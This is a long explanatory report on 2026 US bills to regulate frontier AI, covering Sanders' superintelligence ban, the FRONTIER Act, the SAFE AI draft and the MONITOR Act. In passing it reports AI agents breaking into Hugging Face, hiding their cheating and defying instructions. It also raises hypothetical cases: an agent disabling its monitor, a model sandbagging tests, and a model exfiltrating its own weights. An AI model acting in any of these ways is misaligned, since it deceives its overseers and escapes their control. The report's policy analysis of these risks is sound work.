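The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. This would close the gap that the Romney bill left for internal models, but the words "possess" and "fund" apply to many organizations besides AI companies. A university that had downloaded such a model might be breaking the law, and so might a pension fund that had invested in its developer.

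Reason argued that the list would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. Its best evidence came from the sponsors, who said in a September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". What current models have done so far mostly supports this criticism.

Hacking is the clearest case, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the same agents tried to hide their cheating and told each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. They therefore also had the capacity to deceive, and an ordinary chatbot might too, because it can bluff at poker or write a convincing excuse for missing work.

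According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace doubled and AI caused most of the increase, AI raised the pace by more than half.

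Reason called it debatable whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but said that current models plainly "automate" it. The second claim is less certain, because a system that does a quarter of the work has not automated the whole process. Anthropic would still have trouble denying great acceleration. It told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had probably already crossed that threshold.

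The other two traits are harder to judge. A coding agent that edits its own instructions or writes a new tool for itself has arguably modified its functions, and agents do this routinely. If only changes to the model's weights count, most products would not have this trait. For the other trait, weapons uplift, officials would have to measure against a baseline, as in the Romney bill.

A leading model that was not banned for its weapons capabilities would probably still be illegal because of its hacking ability. The bill would therefore outlaw at least the most capable current systems if officials enforced the list as written.

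Casar had partly addressed this concern in September, when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". That is a fair answer for a program that only reads X-rays, but not for a general model that helps with medical research and can also break into computers. A better defence is that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to retrain a model instead of destroying it. Removing a capability can be difficult, however, because finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair the flaw or exploit it.

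The sponsors might also accept the criticism and say that current models should be illegal. Casar said in the announcement that these models were already too powerful for anyone to control properly. But a voter who supports a ban on future superintelligence may not expect to lose a tool they use at work. The sponsors could narrow the list, for example by banning systems that deceive their operators about safety instead of any system able to deceive a human. They could also give existing products time to comply.

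### Prison for reckless violations

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the Romney bill. Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", according to the summary. The term usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

The Romney bill reserved prison for people who knowingly released a prohibited model. S. 5493 would also punish reckless violations, as Reason pointed out. In criminal law, a reckless person usually knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. Suppose a manager reads that a model in training deceived its testers in three of 200 trials, and lets training continue. The manager knows that the model might meet the legal definition, but may not know that it does.

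Punishing recklessness makes sense. If people could be imprisoned only for what they knew for certain, companies would have an incentive not to test their models. But the penalty is hard to justify when the list of traits is so broad, because almost every manager at a leading AI company has seen some evidence that its models can deceive or hack.

### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

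The temporary pause would apply to "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, Stan reported. The Romney bill and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill both use a threshold ten times higher. The developer with 50,000 chips from the earlier examples would reach the new one in:

10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^5 seconds, or about 5.8 days

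The university laboratory with 500 chips would need about 19 months. Even GPT-4, from 2023, was probably above the new threshold, so the pause would stop companies from training many models that are no longer close to the frontier.

The pause would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives the industry an unusual reason to want a regulator quickly. But Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders, so opponents of regulation could end up prolonging the pause by refusing to do either. Full staffing is also a poor condition for ending the pause, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. The sponsors could rewrite the bill so that the pause ends when the department's first rules take effect.

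After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit a plan to the department before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it publicly. The Romney framework required only notice before training. Under S. 5493, the developer with 50,000 chips would come under the rules after 5.8 days of computing and could spend much longer than that waiting for the department. The department, advised by a board of experts, would also monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

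### Should the United States pause before China agrees?

The bill would direct the AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The United States would start its own pause without waiting for those agreements, which was one of the main objections to the bill.

Marcus called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Some AI executives had supported a pause only if others joined it. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office about an earlier bill of his, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would back a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. Both statements support an international agreement more than they support S. 5493.

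The cost of pausing alone depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast China moves in the meantime. If American companies lead by *L* months and stop for *P* months, while Chinese companies advance at a fraction *f* of the normal pace, the remaining lead is:

lead = *L* − *f* × *P*

With an eight-month lead and a twelve-month pause, the United States would end up four months behind if Chinese companies continued at their normal pace (*f* = 1), but would still be two months ahead if they advanced at half that pace. They might slow down if they had relied on imitating American models, or if export controls kept them short of chips. The bill calls for export controls as part of its international policy, but it sets no maximum length for the pause, so nobody could calculate the risk in advance.

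The calculation assumes that being ahead protects the United States. That is true if the main danger is a hostile government with better AI, but not if it is superintelligence escaping from whoever builds it. Sanders considers escape the main danger, and told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products while they were losing control. If only the United States paused, Americans would still be exposed to a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, so even on his view a pause works much better with an agreement that includes China.

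Sanders argued that an agreement was possible, saying that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The example shows that rivals can agree on limits, but Reagan did not give up American missiles before the Soviets agreed to give up theirs. A ban on superintelligence would also be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors could count, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a banned model or running ordinary software. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a more modest start.

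Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules but does not answer the objection about China. A compromise would be to pass the pause now but have it start only when China accepted a similar one. That would protect the American lead, but China could delay the pause for as long as it liked.

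### Support from AI employees, and doubts about the method

Several people who work at leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and argued that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti reported that Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. These employees see the technology more closely than most voters do, but companies like theirs employ thousands of people, so a few endorsements do not show what most of their colleagues think.

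The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the aim but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

Marcus agreed with more of the plan. He supported a new AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposed a permanent ban that only Congress could lift. He preferred a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. It would let companies build more powerful general systems once they had demonstrated "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they could control them. Nobody yet knows how to give that assurance for superintelligence, so for now this rule might stop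 the same research as the ban, but it would give companies a reason to solve the problem, because they could then continue. Marcus also thought the bill neglected current harms in favour of hypothetical ones. That criticism is weaker now that the precursor list is public, because the list includes hacking, which has already happened.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, rejected the aim as well. A ban on advances in AI would be "a profound mistake", he said in a statement from ITIF (2026), because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Many of those benefits could come from systems well short of superintelligence, so the permanent ban might hold back few of them for now. The objection is stronger against the pause and the precursor list, which would hold back far more.

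### No Republican partner

Neither Roll Call nor Cappelletti named a Republican sponsor when the text came out, and Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Outside Congress, Sanders had an ally on the right in Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. Both men opposed new AI data centres and attended a conference on AI in September.

Republicans in Congress who worried about extreme risk supported milder bills. Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill would still let companies build superintelligence. Hawley's testing bill would have the government draft options for preventing superintelligence but would not ban it.

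### Casar's narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans, according to Reason.

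People worry about recursive self-improvement because each new system could shorten the wait for the next. Suppose the first improved model takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time approaches a limit:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

In this simple model, any number of generations would fit into two years, and officials would have almost no time to test the later ones. If every generation took 12 months, ten would take ten years. GovAI found preliminary evidence that the feedback could radically accelerate progress. Thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions more.

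Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, doubts that current figures point to such an explosion. He noted that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need human engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in research too, because they do the work that is hardest to specify as a task. Even so, he thinks regulators should watch for a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight. He thinks this would be easier to regulate than superintelligence or a compute threshold.

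His distinction would help Casar write a better bill. When asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. If Casar simply reused the first precursor trait, the narrower bill, like the broad one, could outlaw research tools that companies already use.

A definition based on the closed loop would allow more. A company could still have agents write most of its code, as long as researchers chose the experiments and approved each training run. The ban would apply if the company let an AI system design its successor, train it and put it in charge of the next round without human approval. The ban would need a standard for real human oversight, since a company could otherwise hire someone to approve every run without reading the plans. Inspectors would also need access to internal records, because a company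 could do all of this before releasing anything. The SAFE AI draft, another proposal from 2026, would instead limit how fast capabilities grow.

Senator John Hickenlooper asked colleagues in November to consider a ban on superintelligence. Casar will be in the majority when Democrats take control of the House in January, which should make it easier to get a hearing on the bill.

In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged the broader plan of a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). S. 5493 will almost certainly expire with this Congress, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

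## Three bills for a federal regulator of frontier AI

Between July and December 2026, members of Congress published three proposals for the Commerce Department to regulate frontier AI. Each would set up evaluations of the leading companies' models and give the department a way to block a dangerous one, as the 2024 bill S. 5616 would have. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed private bodies would check the companies. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release.

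### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan started with a much larger plan, which they published as a discussion draft for comment on 4 June (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its 269 pages also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which had a budget of $15 million (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). It would also have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

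The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state laws so broadly.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the oversight part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress on any subject, as the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* noted. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, so they were better placed to seek a hearing than Hawley and Blumenthal, who were not on the committee that received their bill.

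The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, whereas S. 5616 required a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The bill left out the draft's $100 million for CAISI. Companies would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of a registration system.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

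The bill sorts companies into three sizes, and each size has all the duties of the smaller ones:

- A **frontier developer** has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and tell the department about serious incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
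- A **very large frontier developer** has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in that time. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the department licenses to assess a developer's safety measures.

A company must meet both financial tests to count as a given size. One that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned $2 billion would not need a verifier, even if it had the world's most capable model.

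The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, the opposite of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended in 2024. A developer that used better algorithms to match a model trained with 10^26 operations, but with less compute, would have no duties under the bill, and the department could not impose any without a new law.

**Catastrophic risk** in this bill means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

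- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- by committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, but an AI system with an unintended goal does not meet it on that basis alone. For example, a shoe shop's chatbot that gives out recipes would not meet the definition, though this might count as a loss of control under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

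Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer. The June draft had omitted deception, although state laws covered it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. The bill exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke but has no general exemption for testing, so it would have applied more clearly to the Hugging Face breach than the AI Kill Switch Act would. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, so a report would have been due around 22 July, compared with early August under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit.

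### What a private verifier could do

The annual auditor would check whether a company followed its own safety framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, including for models that only its employees use. The verifier would have to report at least every six months, to the company and the department at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw the findings.

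If the verifier recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send this opinion to the department and publish the verifier's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or failing to answer it, but sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. The department's regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but otherwise a company could publish an unfavourable report and carry on. The verifier's strongest tool is asking the Commerce Secretary to consider an emergency order, which it has 72 hours to do after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

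#### A standard that allows more risk for more useful models

Verifiers would measure companies against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. In money terms, a model passes if:

*B* > *p* × *L*

*B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *L* is the damage it would do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.

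- A model worth $40 billion to society has a 3% chance of causing it. The expected damage is $30 billion, so the model passes.
- A model worth $1 billion has a 0.2% chance of causing it. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the model fails.

The model that passes is 15 times as likely to cause the catastrophe. The company and its customers would receive much of the benefit while everyone shared the risk, so weighing harms against benefits is less sensible here than for many products. A verifier would also have to estimate *p* for an event that has never happened. The Under Secretary, who approves each verifier's methods, could reduce the problem by setting a maximum acceptable probability, though a company might challenge the limit as stricter than the bill's definition.

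### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

Under section 8, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore act at once on the chatbot in the earlier example, which can help people make a virus. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably require deaths or damage first.

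An order could go through these stages:

1. **Day 0.** The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but not if the danger is too close.
2. **Day 10.** This is the last day for the company to request a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence.
3. **Day 40.** The Secretary must have decided the case, if the company waited until day 10 to ask.
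4. **Day 45.** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.

The company could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for more than six weeks without a judge reviewing the evidence. However, every order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, details that Anthropic did not receive in June.

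Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum under the Kill Switch Act, but anyone who willfully defied one could also go to prison for up to ten years. The order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid it by retraining the model under a new name. Like a kill switch, the order could not stop the use of copies that outsiders had already downloaded.

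Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This addresses a weakness in the Kill Switch Act, which would let an administration use an older power with fewer safeguards. But section 8 would apply only if the government cited such a risk as its reason. Officials who said they were keeping technology from foreigners, as they did in June, could argue that it did not apply.

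The exclusivity rule also conflicts with Lieu's bill. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to add that reference or risk a dispute over whether Homeland Security could still order a shutdown.

### The SAFE AI draft

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Beyer said the three were still seeking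 advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees.

The plan goes further than the FRONTIER Act in four ways.

Government evaluators would work at developers' sites, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. An evaluator on site can notice problems that never reach a formal report. For example, they might overhear engineers joking about an agent that keeps switching off its monitor. But evaluators who spend years among a company's employees may come to share their view of what is normal, so the government would need to rotate its staff.

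**Tests before internal use.** A developer would have to test a model before its own employees used it, and again before release. Testing before internal use matters most for loss-of-control risk, because a model that writes code for its developer may have access to the computers that store its weights, while a customer's copy does not. The Romney bill did not cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers assess it, but would not make the company wait for a test first.

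**Liability for unintended actions.** Developers would be liable for actions their models took that the developers had not intended. OpenAI did not tell its agents to break into Hugging Face, and in an ordinary negligence case Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. If the final text makes developers pay regardless of fault, victims would have a much easier case and companies would have a strong reason to monitor their agents. Such a rule could also make a developer responsible for a customer's reckless instructions, unless the text divides liability between them.

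**Limits on the growth of capabilities** are the most ambitious part of the draft and bring it closest to Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement. Suppose the government measured capability by the length of the tasks a model could finish alone, and let that length double once a year. A company whose models doubled it every four months would reach eight times the starting length in a year, but could use only twice the starting length. Officials and safety researchers would gain time to study each generation of models. But a company often can't predict how capable a model will be before training it, and might deliberately do badly on the government's chosen test. A limit that applied only to American companies would also raise the objection about China that Sanders and Casar faced.

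#### The 18-month delay

Most of the draft's duties would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before Trump's term ends, so the next administration would do nearly all of the enforcement.

Some delay is unavoidable, because the government would have to hire evaluators, write rules and decide what the tests should measure. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the opposite fault, since its duties might begin before the testing program exists. But 18 months is a long time in AI. By the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of a halving every eight months, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model would fall in that time to:

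10^26 × (1/2)^(18/8) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

The developer with 50,000 chips from the earlier examples could then train such a model in about 12 days instead of 58.

The FRONTIER Act would not start much sooner. Its regulations on verifiers are due 180 days after enactment, and companies have up to a year after the first verifier is licensed to hire one. If the department issued the regulations on the last day allowed and licensed a verifier that same day, companies would have to hire one by 545 days after enactment, which is also about 18 months. The first report might arrive six months later. But the Act's emergency power would take effect immediately. The SAFE AI sponsors could reduce the harm their delay could cause by starting emergency authority and incident reporting at once, since neither needs a staff of trained evaluators.

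### Schiff's MONITOR Act and Cantwell's framework

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a "major AI safety package", according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers of the most advanced models to get approval before release, and independent verification organizations would help carry out the checks. That Congress had a month left, so in practice the bill served as a proposal for the new Senate.

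Schiff's bill requires government approval before a company releases its model, so the model stays unreleased if officials do nothing. Under S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act, the company may release the model unless someone stops it. The approval requirement protects the public best when a company plans to publish a model's weights, but an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model for months.

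Whether government approval became a bottleneck would depend on the number of models and testers. If five companies each released six models a year, the government would have 30 to approve. A team that spent four weeks on each could finish 13 a year, so three teams would be enough, provided the releases did not all arrive together. The bottleneck would be much worse if every small update needed approval.

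In September, Schiff (2026) had already described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require every company to have them. The SAFE AI draft's resident evaluators are close to that idea.

His bill would join Maria Cantwell's October framework for catastrophic risks. Cantwell wants government scientists to do the testing, so she may not accept a system that depends on private verifiers. On the day she published her framework, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, Law360 reported.

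### One model under the three proposals

Suppose all the duties in each proposal are in force, and a company big enough to need a verifier trains a model on 50,000 chips. Training passes 10^26 operations on day 58. The company gives the model to its own engineers on day 70 and plans to release it on day 150. On day 90, during a routine task, the model copies part of its own weights to an outside server without being told to. Staff find the copy the same day and delete it.

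Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the company must register with the department before training the model. It uses its own safety framework to decide whether engineers can use the model on day 70, and no outsider has to approve the decision. The company must report the copying by day 93. The verifier concludes that its last favourable report no longer holds, and tells the department within seven days. The verifier also recommends moving the weights to computers that the model can't reach. The company promises to do this after the launch, and the verifier calls the answer inadequate. The company may still release the model on day 150, unless the Secretary decides that the risk is catastrophic and imminent. That may be hard to show, since the copying hurt nobody and the copy was incomplete.

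Under the **SAFE AI draft**, the model must undergo testing before day 70. If the tests show that it will copy itself, the company can fix the fault before engineers start using it. If the tests miss the fault, government evaluators are already on site on day 90 and can examine the records that afternoon. The company is liable for what the model did, though in this case the damage is small. More tests follow before release, and officials could use the emergency authority if they found a serious and immediate danger. The limits on growth could hold the model back even if it had never copied anything.

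The **MONITOR Act** requires approval at release, which is too late to prevent the copying. But the company can't launch on day 150 with only a promise. If a verification organization finds the weights exposed, the government can withhold approval until the company has moved them.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers with a federal licence, alongside the company | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
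| When | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Before internal use and before release | Before release |
| Standard | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Federal safety requirements and limits on capability growth | The government's conditions for approval |
| Who can stop the model | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Government, under emergency authority | Government, by withholding approval |

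The SAFE AI draft gives the government the earliest warning, and the MONITOR Act gives it the most control over release. A law could combine the two by requiring tests before internal use and approval before release. The FRONTIER Act's detailed rules on hearings, deadlines and courts would be useful in either system, because a company needs to be able to contest a refusal of approval just as much as it needs to be able to contest an emergency order.

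### Private or government testers?

Supporters of private verifiers think a market can keep up with AI better than an agency can. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could pay engineers more than the civil service does, and a firm with a better test could win customers from its rivals.

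Each very large developer would choose and pay the verifier that inspects it, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when they gave top grades to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. The FRONTIER Act would require rules on conflicts of interest, and the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had warned about the fault and the developer had ignored the advice. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency, but this exception may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

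The bill would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone is killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the worst penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence, so Freedman's market would be less accountable for outcomes than he suggested.

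Government evaluators do not need to please the companies, and they can more easily hold the security clearances that weapons tests require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examined a different plan for private assessors, suggested that government tests could be faster and more independent while there were only about five frontier laboratories. It also warned that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Twenty evaluators at each of five companies, at $400,000 a year each for pay and support, would cost:

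5 × 20 × $400,000 = $40 million

That is nearly three times CAISI's $15 million budget but less than half of the $100 million that the June draft proposed. It is also less than 0.5% of the $10 billion a company must spend to count as very large.

Money would not protect the evaluators from political pressure. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company might reasonably fear that an administration would use a bad test result to punish it. Private verifiers are more independent of the White House, although the department would control their licences. It may be best for government staff to test for classified dangers and private firms to check the rest, with each able to see the other's results.

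Industry has objected to outside inspection of either kind. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lets companies impose security rules on verifiers and redact what they publish, and it exempts reports from public-records requests. Those measures would keep rivals from reading the reports. A verifier's employee could still take a job with a rival, though a waiting period before such moves would help.

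Anthropic offered lawmakers its own alternative, which POLITICO published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic had said in June that it wanted the government to have statutory power to block unsafe deployments, so the details of that power mattered more than the company's general support for it.

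### One national rule or a federal floor

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The three state laws cover almost exactly these subjects. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the July bill's has no end date.

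The bill forbids states to enforce such obligations as well as to adopt them, so it probably covers laws already in force, though a lawyer for California could argue that those are not "new". States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud and injury, protect children, and regulate businesses that use AI.

The bar on state rules also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's own requirements begin at 10^26 training operations. A company that trained a dangerous biology model with 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill, and no state could require a special audit of it for catastrophic risk. The sponsors could close this gap by limiting preemption to the developers that the federal rules cover.

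There is a reasonable case for a single federal rule, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect decide what everyone else may use. Separate audits and reports for several states would also take up safety staff's time without necessarily making a model safer. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, praised its "clear, uniform" standards as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws, according to Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. In return, the bill would let state attorneys general receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

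But states could not improve the standards they enforce. If the Under Secretary set weak ones, a state would have to enforce them or do nothing. States have also moved faster than Congress, which has yet to pass any of these bills. Bullock objected to the June draft on the grounds that a federal law can leave the public worse protected if it removes state rules and puts too little in their place, and that objection applies here too.

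Trahan changed her position in November. On the day the SAFE AI outline appeared, she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws with stronger protections and displace those with weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. She had not released the new text by the end of the month, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, so someone has to decide which state laws are stricter. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, a state deadline of 24 hours is stricter. A state law that allows five days but also covers smaller companies is looser on the deadline and stricter on coverage. Courts would have to decide whether to compare such a law with the federal one as a whole or provision by provision, and companies would not know which rules applied until the courts ruled. Congress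 could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring that each duty be compared separately and by letting companies send the same report to every government that asks for one.

The SAFE AI draft would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Its Republican sponsor, Maloy, saw this as an advantage because Utah could still write its own safeguards. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a minimum as well. By January, at least three House proposals for frontier AI rules may therefore let states go further, but the only one Obernolte has signed would not.

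## How sponsors find partners in the other party

By the end of November 2026, Lori Trahan had a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act but no Republican partner for it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she was still talking to Jay Obernolte, who led the original bill with her. Of the three current proposals for a frontier AI regulator, only the SAFE AI draft had support from both parties, and Celeste Maloy was its only Republican supporter.

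The table compares nine proposals. The counts include lead sponsors and come from bill trackers and members' announcements, so they may miss people who signed on late.

| Proposal | Sponsors and cosponsors | Where the partners had worked together | Main risk | What came before it | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-launch bill (2023) | House: 21 Democrats (Lieu, Beyer), 5 Republicans (Buck). Senate: 3 Democrats (Markey), 1 independent | Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees (Lieu, Buck) | AI launching nuclear weapons | ChatGPT's release | In committee; weaker language became law in 2024 |
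| Romney group's bill (2024) | 2 Republicans (Romney, Jerry Moran), 2 Democrats (Reed, Hassan), 1 independent (King) | Homeland Security subcommittee (Romney, Hassan) | Misuse | Hearings in September 2023 | In committee |
| Testing bill (2025) | 2 Republicans (Hawley, Blackburn), 1 Democrat (Blumenthal) | Judiciary subcommittee on technology (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Misuse and loss of control | Hearings and framework of 2023 | In committee |
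| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | 1 Democrat (Lieu), 1 Republican (Nathaniel Moran) | Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees, 2023–24 | Mainly loss of control | Directive against Anthropic; Hugging Face breach | In committee |
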